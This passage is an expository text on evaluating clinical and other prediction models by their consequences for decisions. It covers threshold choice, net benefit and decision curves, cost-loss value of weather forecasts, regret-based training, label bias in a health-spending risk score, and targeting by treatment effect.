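The clinic's 10% threshold came from the costs of the two errors, on the assumption that correct decisions cost nothing. In practice a patient may die of a cancer that doctors found and treated. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, therefore start from four costs, one for each combination of action and outcome. If a patient has probability $p$ of being ill, acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{TP}+(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}+(1-p)\,C_{TN}$. The subscripts stand for true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. The two expected costs are equal when $p$ is

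$$t=\frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}.$$

The harm of acting needlessly is $C_{FP}-C_{TN}$, and the benefit of acting on someone who is ill is $C_{FN}-C_{TP}$. The odds at the threshold, $t/(1-t)$, equal the harm divided by the benefit.

Wynants and colleagues apply the formula to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, which they put at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors detect and treat, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a healthy woman who only has the ultrasound scan. The harm of needless surgery is 5 (5 − 0) and the benefit of treating a cancer is 80 (95 − 15), so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. A surgeon who accepts these figures should be willing to perform up to 16 needless operations to treat one cancer.

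The relation can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how harmful they consider one error relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

Researchers often use the data to set the threshold instead, for example by choosing the one with the fewest errors. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, where 41% of the tumours were malignant, this threshold was 31%. Among 1,000 such women, a 31% threshold misses about 49 cancers and a 6% threshold about 8. The higher threshold also spares about 140 more women a needless operation, but at 16 needless operations per missed cancer, that makes up for only 9 missed cancers. By the same measure,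 a surgeon who used the 31% threshold would do worse than one who operated on everyone without a model.

### Net benefit

Once the threshold is known, a model's results reduce to a single figure. With $N$ patients,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Net benefit counts each true positive as one unit and subtracts the harm of a needless action, measured in the same unit, for each false positive. In the clinic, model B finds 9 of the 10 ill patients and flags 20 healthy ones, so its net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.09 − 0.20/9, or 0.068. Multiplying by 100 patients and by 9 units of harm per missed illness gives 61, the decision value from the original calculation. Net benefit is the decision value per patient relative to treating nobody, where one unit is the benefit of treating one ill patient.

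Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. If a share $\pi$ of patients have the disease, treating everyone has a net benefit of $\pi-(1-\pi)\,t/(1-t)$. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of both policies.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the ADNEX model as a case study, with data on 894 women due to have an ovarian tumour removed, 434 of whom had cancer. The surgeon must choose between advanced surgery, which suits a cancer, and a more conservative operation. Surgeons are commonly advised to choose advanced surgery when the probability of cancer is 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each cancer treated.

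| Policy at a 10% threshold | Cancers given advanced surgery | Needless advanced operations | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Follow ADNEX with every probability divided by 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a perfect model | 434 | 0 | 0.485 |

ADNEX's net benefit is only 0.014 higher than that of advanced surgery for everyone, but the gain is not negligible when counted in patients. Surgeons who follow ADNEX miss 20 cancers but spare 296 women a needless advanced operation. One missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, so the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the 296. The remaining gain is equivalent to sparing 116 of the 894 women without missing any cancer. A perfect model would spare all 460 women without cancer, so ADNEX achieves about a quarter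 of the possible improvement. Its AUROC of 0.91 doesn't measure this improvement, because AUROC doesn't compare the model with what surgeons would otherwise do.

Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91 because the patients stay in the same order. But every woman's predicted risk is then at most 1%, so a surgeon who applies the 10% threshold chooses conservative surgery for all of them and misses all 434 cancers. The model's net benefit falls to zero, compared with 0.428 for giving everyone advanced surgery.

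A related measure, expected cost, would miss this failure because it adds up the costs of the two errors at whichever cut-off makes the total smallest. Moving the cut-off from 10% to a fraction of 1% would undo the division. Expected cost therefore suits a hospital that will tune the cut-off on its own patients before using the model, while net benefit suits one whose doctors will use the probabilities as given.

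Both measures count the same benefit for every ill patient who gets the treatment, so a model that accurately finds ill patients whom the treatment cannot help would still score well.

### Thirty-two measures and two tests

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues apply two tests to 32 measures for evaluating medical prediction models. A measure passes the first test if it is proper, meaning that no model can expect a better score than the true probabilities would get. It passes the second if it either describes purely statistical performance or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. In the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 17 measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and only the F1 score passes neither.

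The F1 score is popular in machine learning for rare events. It combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of events that the model flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, whatever the doctor's threshold. It fails the first test at any threshold that implies one error is worse than the other, unless the threshold equals the event rate. Van Calster and colleagues show this with 2,000 simulated datasets in which about 30% of patients have the event and the threshold is 10%. The true probabilities have an average F1 of 0.500, but an overconfident model, whose log-odds are all twice what they should be, scores 0.562. Net benefit ranks them correctly, at 0.231 for the true probabilities and 0.204 for the overconfident model.

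F1 fails the second test because its formula leaves out true negatives, the healthy patients whom the model classifies correctly. Leaving them out is a judgement about what matters, so F1 is not purely statistical, but the formula does not account for how harmful each kind of error is, which could justify that judgement. F1 also depends on which outcome the analyst calls the event. For the same classifications, ADNEX has an F1 of 0.82 when the event is cancer and 0.76 when it is a benign tumour.

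Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and most other measures that rest on sorting patients into high and low risk fail only the first test. Van Calster and colleagues saw this effect when they recalibrated ADNEX, which had predicted too few cancers. The data contained 23% more cancers than the sum of its probabilities. Raising the probabilities moved about 13 more women with cancer and about 105 more without it above the 10% threshold. That threshold accepts up to nine operations on women without cancer for each cancer found, so the change was a very slight gain, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, so a developer guided by either would have rejected the correction.

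A measure can pass both tests without showing whether a model is useful. AUROC passes, although the division by 100 does not change it. Expected calibration error also passes, although it cannot represent any user's losses. Van Calster and colleagues list calibration error as strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best value. That seems too generous, since giving everyone the base rate also achieves perfect calibration. Of the 17 measures, only net benefit, its standardized version and expected cost assess decisions. Van Calster and colleagues say that good discrimination and calibration do not justify using a model in practice. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event.

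### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so readers who weigh the harms of unnecessary and missed treatment differently can each find the net benefit at their own threshold. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006. The plot has two reference lines. The line for treating nobody is flat at zero. The line for treating everyone starts at the event rate, falls as the threshold rises, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the event rate.

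The sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report for ADNEX are enough to calculate several points on its curve.

| Threshold | Needless operations accepted per cancer | Follow ADNEX | Treat all | Treat none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 31% | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 41% | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0 |
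| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0 |

At 6% the model adds little, because a surgeon with that threshold would operate on almost everyone anyway. Its advantage over the better reference line is greatest at 41%, the rate of cancer in these data, where a surgeon without a model would have no reason to prefer one policy to the other. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference", which they think would remove many of the difficulties people have with these plots.

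One common misuse is to draw the curve over thresholds that nobody would apply. *Machine learning-based prediction model for 28-day mortality in acute kidney injury patients* compares a new model with five older scores over thresholds from 0 to 100% and concludes that the new model is better throughout. A threshold of 90% means that acting needlessly is nine times as bad as failing to act on a patient who will die within 28 days, which few doctors would accept. Below 25%, where thresholds for a deadly condition are more likely to lie, the paper describes the methods as comparable. Its case for the new model therefore depends on the thresholds that matter least to doctors. Van Calster and colleagues advise researchers to show only reasonable thresholds.

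Another misuse is to pick the threshold with the highest net benefit, as *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* does. A calibrated model's net benefit never rises as the threshold increases, as the ADNEX table shows. Picking the highest net benefit therefore favours the lowest threshold on the plot, where false positives get almost no weight. The threshold expresses what the doctor and patient care about, so it can't be read from the curve.

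Many researchers never draw a decision curve. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed machine learning models that predict deaths and complications in cardiac surgery, and found that most studies reported only discrimination. In one comparison of more than 220,000 patients, the new models had an AUROC of about 0.83 and the established EuroSCORE II about 0.82. The new models had a higher net benefit but were no better calibrated, and the investigators judged the clinical impact modest.

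### Disagreement about the costs

Evaluators who use net benefit usually ask for a range of thresholds, because it can be hard to say precisely how the harm of a needless treatment compares with the benefit of a needed one. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries discussed how many needless advanced operations they would accept for each cancer treated, and their answers implied thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 needless operations per cancer, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to 3 for every 2 cancers. In the 894 women, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either reference policy throughout this range, so clinicians who preferred different thresholds within it could still agree to use the model.

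Wynants and colleagues recommend asking for the largest number of false positives a person would tolerate to find one true case, and then for sensible upper and lower bounds on the threshold. For severe illness, they expect the upper bound to be no more than 50%, because most people consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. In *Development and initial evaluation of a clinical prediction model*, a study of psychosis that does not respond to standard drugs, 15 clinicians instead discussed two patient histories and gave the risk at which they would switch to clozapine, a more hazardous drug.

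How researchers ask about harms can matter more than whom they ask. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports interviews with 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about when to treat suspected tuberculosis that a sputum test has not confirmed. When the physicians rated the harm of each error on a ten-point scale, they rated failing to treat a median of 3 times as harmful as treating needlessly, which implies a treatment threshold of 25%. The threshold was about 6% when the researchers calculated the harms from published data, about 3% when they used the physicians' own estimates of the death rates, and 2% when they also included the physicians' regret over an avoidable death. A ten-point scale makes it hard to express a ratio of 30 to 1, which probably explains part of the gap.

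Official bodies also disagree about how high a person's risk of heart disease should be before preventive treatment is recommended. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered their threshold, and the US Preventive Services Task Force set a higher one in a later guideline. Wynants and colleagues thought even the later threshold was too low.

A range from 2% to 25% is wide, but it excludes most possible thresholds. The dispute over the threshold affects the choice of model only if the models' decision curves cross within that range.

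### Limited capacity and ignored advice

Net benefit assumes that every patient above the threshold gets the intervention. Suppose the clinic has only 10 specialist appointments for the 29 patients whom model B flags. The model gives all 29 the same output, so the clinic picks 10 at random. On average, it refers 3.1 ill patients and 6.9 healthy ones, and the decision value falls from 61 to 21. The value would fall less with a model that also ranked the flagged patients.

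Scarcity changes the threshold as well as the number of patients treated. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, a false positive delays treatment for someone who needs it. This makes false positives more harmful, which raises the threshold.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) calculates the net benefit that a hospital can realize given its resources. In its example, if the number of intensive care beds is fixed, patients above the threshold get no benefit from the model once the beds are full. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm because it takes a bed from surgery. Including the constraint in the analysis changes the best way to allocate the beds.

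Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022) describes a similar analysis of a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 12 months. Staff use it to decide which patients to offer a conversation about end-of-life care. A conversation saves about $8,400 if the patient needed one and costs about $3,300 if not, so the threshold is 3,300/(3,300 + 8,400), or 28%. But each conversation involves several staff and many steps over about two days, and some patients go home before it can happen. The team simulated 500 hospital days with limited staff and time, and found that the hospital could obtain 75% of the possible benefit by following up half of the discharged patients as outpatients. Team leader Nigam Shah said that without this study, the hospital might simply have hired more inpatient staff, which would have been less cost-effective.

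Some hospitals choose the threshold by workload from the start. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme in which clinicians see how many alerts each threshold would produce, what share would be correct and how many events the alerts would catch. One option is to aim for two or three alerts per true case. This is sensible planning, but the share of correct alerts is an average over everyone flagged. The decision threshold applies to the flagged patient with the lowest risk. With ADNEX at a 10% threshold, 72% of the flagged women have cancer, even though a woman is flagged when her predicted risk is only 10%. A team that required one correct alert in three could easily include patients for whom the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit.

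The formula also assumes that people follow the advice. If surgeons ignored ADNEX for a random half of the women and gave all of those women advanced surgery, the gain over treating everyone would halve. But people rarely disregard advice at random. A surgeon who overrode the low-risk results for 10 of the 20 cancers the model missed, and followed every other low-risk result, would nearly double the gain. Net benefit therefore estimates the value of the model's output to a user who always follows it, and real users may do better or worse.

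### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters reached the same mathematics through the cost-loss model. A user can either pay $C$ for protection, whether or not bad weather comes, or go unprotected and lose $L$ if it does. Protection prevents the whole loss. If the probability of bad weather is $p$, the expected loss without protection is $pL$, so protecting is better when $p$ exceeds $C/L$. The four-cost formula gives the same threshold when true and false positives each cost $C$, a false negative costs $L$ and a true negative costs 0.

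*MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents an AI system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, gives the user's average expense as

$$E=\frac{(TP+FP)\,C+FN\cdot L}{N}.$$

A user who never protects pays $(TP+FN)\,L/N$. Subtracting the first expense from the second gives the saving from using the forecast:

$$\frac{TP\,(L-C)-FP\cdot C}{N}=(L-C)\left[\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{C}{L-C}\right].$$

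Because $t=C/L$, the fraction $C/(L-C)$ is the odds at the threshold, and the expression in square brackets is net benefit. A farmer deciding whether to cover crops against frost and a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a suspected cancer can use the same formula.

The two fields differ mainly in how they present results. Forecasters usually report relative economic value. On this scale, the clinic's model B scores 0.68, and ADNEX, at the 10% threshold, scores 0.25. The scale makes forecasts of different events easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much money or health is at stake.

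### The economic value of AI weather forecasts

AI weather models now match or beat traditional physics-based models on many standard measures of forecast quality, but which is worth more to a user depends on that user's costs. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Centre's physics-based model with its AI model for cities exposed to weather hazards. In some cities in southern Europe, the physics-based model caught more of the events, which made it the better choice when protection was cheap relative to the possible loss. The AI model gave fewer false alarms and was better when protection was expensive.

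Olivetti and colleagues also altered the cost-loss model to allow for users who stop trusting forecasts after repeated false alarms, and for losses that compound when the forecast misses several events in a row. These changes often altered which forecast ranked highest. They assumed the loss of trust rather than measuring it, but leaving it out would mean assuming that trust never falls.

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tests how well general scores predict such differences. It compares ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each for every date in 2021. In the frost task, a farmer in Europe decides whether to protect plants that die below a certain temperature. The researchers varied this temperature from −4 to 4°C, along with the cost of protecting the plants needlessly relative to the cost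 of losing them.

Fifteen days ahead, the AI model and the physics-based model had similar overall scores for temperature. For hardy plants that only die in severe cold, using the AI model led to costs up to 15% lower than using the physics-based model. For plants that die in mild cold, it led to costs up to 11% higher. In a similar task about protecting people from heat, the AI model cut costs by up to 9% ten days ahead when only high temperatures were dangerous. The differences in cost were small for wind farms deciding how much power to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because a wind farm needs good forecasts at all wind speeds, which a general score measures, whereas the farmer only needs them near the temperature that kills the plants.

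These costs come from a simulation with invented but plausible cost functions and farmers who always choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The researchers also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, so differences between the records may explain some of the gap. They are less likely to explain why the ranking changes between hardy and delicate plants, since the same two records apply to both.

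Like physics-based ensembles, AI ensembles are useful to more people than single forecasts. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), an AI ensemble predicting unusual warmth one day ahead had value for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.01 and 0.71, while a single AI forecast had value only between 0.06 and 0.56. Users gain most from the ensemble when protection costs very little compared with their potential loss, because they want to act on small probabilities, which a single forecast can't give.

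*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) estimates the dollar value of using AI weather models to help electricity companies decide when to send repair crews ahead of a storm. Relative economic value peaked at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the outages, and fell from 0.377 one day ahead to 0.302 five days ahead. Under the central assumptions, sending crews early was worthwhile if it cost less than $1,546 per county per day. This limit rose to $15,457 if the crews cut repair times by 50% and each megawatt-hour of lost supply cost customers $5,000. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from the assumptions about repair times and customer losses.

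Uncertainty this large is normal in the field. A review by the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery covered 175 journal articles on the economic benefits of weather forecasts and observations. Most relied on theoretical models, and their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude even within narrow subsectors. Comparisons of two forecasts at a stated cost-loss ratio are more trustworthy than dollar totals because they need fewer assumptions.

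### Regret when a program makes the choice

Many predictions go to an optimizer, a program that searches a large set of options for the best one. A delivery company, for example, may predict the travel time on every road and use an optimizer to find the fastest route. An evaluator can still compare the chosen option with the one that was actually best, even though the decision has no single threshold.

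Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs, $S$ the set of permitted options and $v^*(\hat c)$ the option that looks cheapest under the predictions. When the total cost is a sum over the parts of the option, such as the roads on a route, *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) gives the regret as

$$\text{regret}(\hat c,c)=c^\top v^*(\hat c)-c^\top v^*(c).$$

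A model's score on a decision is how much worse the chosen option actually is than the best option. For example, if two roads to the same place take 10 and 12 minutes, choosing the slower road gives a score of 2 minutes.

| Predicted times (minutes) | Average error | Road chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 and 11.4 | 1.05 minutes | the 12-minute road | 2 minutes |
| 20 and 30 | 14 minutes | the 10-minute road | 0 |

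A driver who relies on the close predictions takes the slower road, because those predictions rank the roads in the wrong order. The poor predictions rank them correctly, so a driver who uses them takes the faster one.

Decision value is the regret of the baseline decision minus the regret of the decision made with the predictions. It measures how much the predictions improve on the baseline, while regret measures how far a decision is from perfect. A driver who would have taken the 10-minute road anyway gains nothing from the second set of predictions, even though its regret is zero.

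*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposed training models to minimize regret directly instead of prediction error. Its predict-then-optimize loss, or SPO loss, is the regret with a rule for ties. When several options tie for the lowest predicted cost, the regret is calculated for the worst of them. Without this rule, a model could predict a cost of zero for every road, which would make all routes tie, and sometimes have zero loss. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) gives the same reason for breaking ties this way.

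Training on this loss is difficult because most machine learning methods improve a model by changing its predictions slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A small change rarely alters which road looks faster, so the regret stays flat and jumps only when the order flips. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) explains that the gradient of the regret is zero almost everywhere, which gives training no direction to follow.

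Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with a smoother upper bound, the SPO+ loss:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{v\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)^\top v+2\hat c^\top v^*(c)-c^\top v^*(c).$$

For the two roads, the SPO+ loss simplifies to $\max(0,\,2-2d)$, where $d$ is the predicted time on the slower road minus the predicted time on the faster one. The close predictions have $d=-0.1$ and a loss of 2.2, slightly above their regret of 2. The loss falls steadily as $d$ rises, so training pushes the predictions towards the right order. It reaches zero when $d$ is 1 minute, half the true difference, so the poor predictions, with $d=10$, have zero loss. Under certain conditions on the data, minimizing the SPO+ loss also minimizes expected regret.

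In experiments on finding shortest paths and choosing investment portfolios, Elmachtoub and Grigas got better decisions by training on regret than by ordinary training, especially when the model was too simple to capture how costs arise. A model that can't correctly predict the average cost of every road has to make errors somewhere, and training on regret moves them to places where they don't change the choice. If the model could predict those averages correctly, it would choose the best route on average however it was trained.

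Training with this method can be slow when the options are whole routes or schedules, because each step requires solving the optimization problem again. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) describes solving an easier version of the problem, in which the program may choose fractions of an option. This trains faster and performs about as well. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) explains that if the predicted values grow far larger than the true ones, the training signal no longer depends on how much worse a wrong choice is, and the model merely learns to imitate the best past decisions.

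Predictions trained on regret can also mislead anyone who uses them for something else. Suppose the driver can now take a train that always takes 15 minutes. If the model predicts 20 and 30 minutes for the roads, the driver takes the train and loses 5 minutes. If it predicts 11.5 and 11.4, the driver still takes the 12-minute road and loses only 2. Training on regret is therefore safest when the options will stay the same, and a company that expects new routes or new uses has good reason to keep checking ordinary prediction error too.

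## Accurate predictions that lead to the wrong action

Net benefit and regret measure how well a model supports a known decision, but they can't show whether its developers chose the right thing to predict. A hospital may predict how much patients will cost when it needs to know how ill they are, or predict how ill they are when it needs to know which patients it can help. When doctors act on a prediction, they may also change the outcome that evaluators later use to score it. In each case, a model can have good discrimination and calibration while the people it is meant to help end up worse off.

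### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

Many US health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex needs. Dedicated nurses and extra appointments make these programmes expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

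The programme was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but the model's target (the quantity it had learned to predict) was total medical spending. The researchers had spending and health records for the same patients, so they could check the scores against both.

The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in diabetes severity alone implied a 30%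 difference in death rates.

Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer people from getting care even when they have insurance, to lower trust in the health system, and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. A model that predicts spending accurately has to reproduce this gap. More data or a better algorithm would not have solved the problem, because the scores were already accurate predictions of the wrong quantity. Researchers call a stand-in target like spending a proxy, and they call the resulting error label bias.

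To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual later health, which nobody knows at enrolment, so a real model could not be expected to achieve the full increase.

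A more realistic test compared three new models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
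| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, and their overall performance is only roughly similar. The group selected by the third model has 41% more chronic conditions than the group selected by the first, which is a large difference for a programme that exists to manage those conditions. The paper, however, stresses how similar the models' performance is and how much the selected groups differ in racial make-up.

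Doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the same number of patients based on their predicted chronic conditions.

### What followed the study

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training method but replaced spending with an index that combined predicted spending and predicted health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build better health measures into a later version. *Incident 124*, an entry in the AI Incident Database,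 records a letter from two New York State departments to UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm, which Optum had developed.

Guidance for developers now covers the choice of target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an unbiased algorithm as one in which a given score represents the same level of basic need for every patient. Developers can apply this definition only if they measure need separately from the target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the spending target would have passed conventional validity checks because spending is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

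When a model is trained on a stand-in for the outcome that matters, giving it more information can also make its predictions of that outcome worse, contrary to the usual advice to include everything available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains this with arrests, which courts use as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that person has probably committed fewer offences. If the neighbourhood has little influence on offending, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested. In that case, adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

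The researchers prove a general result for the simplest case, where the prediction changes in proportion to the added input. If, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the added input rises with the stand-in but falls with the true target, or the reverse, then leaving that input out gives better predictions of the true target.

They then returned to the hospital programme, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict spending. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more Black patients. A developer who judged the two models by how well they predicted spending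 would have had no reason to remove the extra inputs.

### Risk and the effect of acting

Even a perfect prediction of patients' needs would not determine whom to enrol in a programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal problem, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most.

That assumption is reasonable when an intervention removes the same share of everyone's risk. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, treating 100 people prevents ten heart attacks if each person has a 40% risk and one if each has a 4% risk. Ranking people by risk then also ranks them by benefit. The two rankings differ when the people at highest risk are the hardest to help.

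The quantity the decision needs is the effect of acting on a person with given characteristics. Write $Y(1)$ for the outcome if the person gets the intervention and $Y(0)$ for the outcome if not. The average effect for people with characteristics $x$ is

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x\,\big],$$

which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect. A risk model estimates only one part of it, usually the average of $Y(0)$. The effect is also harder to check, since nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not get the intervention, preferably because chance decided who got it.

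### Reminders for student aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used a field experiment at the City University of New York to compare targeting by risk with targeting by effect. Students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the university and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, sent randomly chosen students texts and emails encouraging them to apply by the June deadline. The reminders raised the share who applied in time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

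The targeting analysis uses the 2017 data, in which 25,167 students had an even chance of getting the reminders. The researchers asked what would have happened if the university could send reminders to only half of them. Choosing that half at random would achieve half the total gain, so any useful rule has to do better.

| Students who get a reminder | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
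| Half of the students, chosen at random | 50% |
| The half least likely to apply in time without one | less than a third |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated by a simpler model | 75% |

In this experiment, the second rule, reminding the students least likely to apply, did worse than choosing students at random. Many people would choose this rule because those students have the most room to improve. It probably did badly because students who were far from applying needed more than a text message. Some had dropped out by the time the reminders went out, and the reminders had less effect on them. The opposite rule, reminding the students most likely to apply anyway, did well. Both rules had seemed plausible beforehand, so an experiment was needed to show which was better.

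The causal forest is a machine learning method for estimating effects. It builds many decision trees, 3,000 in this case, each of which splits students into groups whose responses to the reminder differ as much as possible. To estimate the effect for one student, it compares reminded and unreminded students who often fall into the same groups as that student. Its estimates were noisy and tended to exaggerate the differences between students. In a check where a slope of 1 would mean that the estimated differences were the right size, the slopes ran from 0.55 to 0.79. The forest still ranked students well enough to beat a random choice.

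The simpler model did better by assuming more. It takes a prediction of how likely the student is to apply without a reminder and assumes that the reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha(x)+\beta t,$$

where $P$ is the probability of applying in time, $\alpha(x)$ represents the student's chances without a reminder, and $t$ is 1 with a reminder and 0 without. Suppose the reminder multiplies the odds by 1.3. A student with a 5% chance of applying gains 1.4 percentage points, one with a 50% chance gains 6.5, and one with a 90% chance gains 2.1. The model therefore favours students in the middle. It needs less data because it has to learn only a few numbers about the effect, while the prediction of who will apply unaided comes from ordinary records.

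The simpler model's lead over the forest is modest, with 95% confidence intervals of 67% to 84% for the simpler model and 60% to 77% for the forest. The lead also depends on the true effect having this shape. When the researchers simulated data in which the effect varied much more between students, the forest did better. Halving the simulated sample favoured the simpler model unless the variation was large.

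Targeting by risk failed here, but *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that it usually beat random allocation. Targeting by estimated effect did better still when the estimates were accurate, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. The paper also found that real datasets can be too small to estimate effects accurately. An organisation that has only a risk model may therefore be right to use it, provided it has some reason to think that people at higher risk also gain more. That assumption is safer for a drug that cuts everyone's risk by a similar share than for a text message. Athey and colleagues also cite a study of a customer retention programme, in which targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect.

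### Predictions that change their own outcome

Doctors sometimes withhold a scarce or burdensome treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. In small-cell lung cancer, for example, they can use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients whose predicted survival is short. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a policy can harm patients while the model's discrimination (its ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients) improves.

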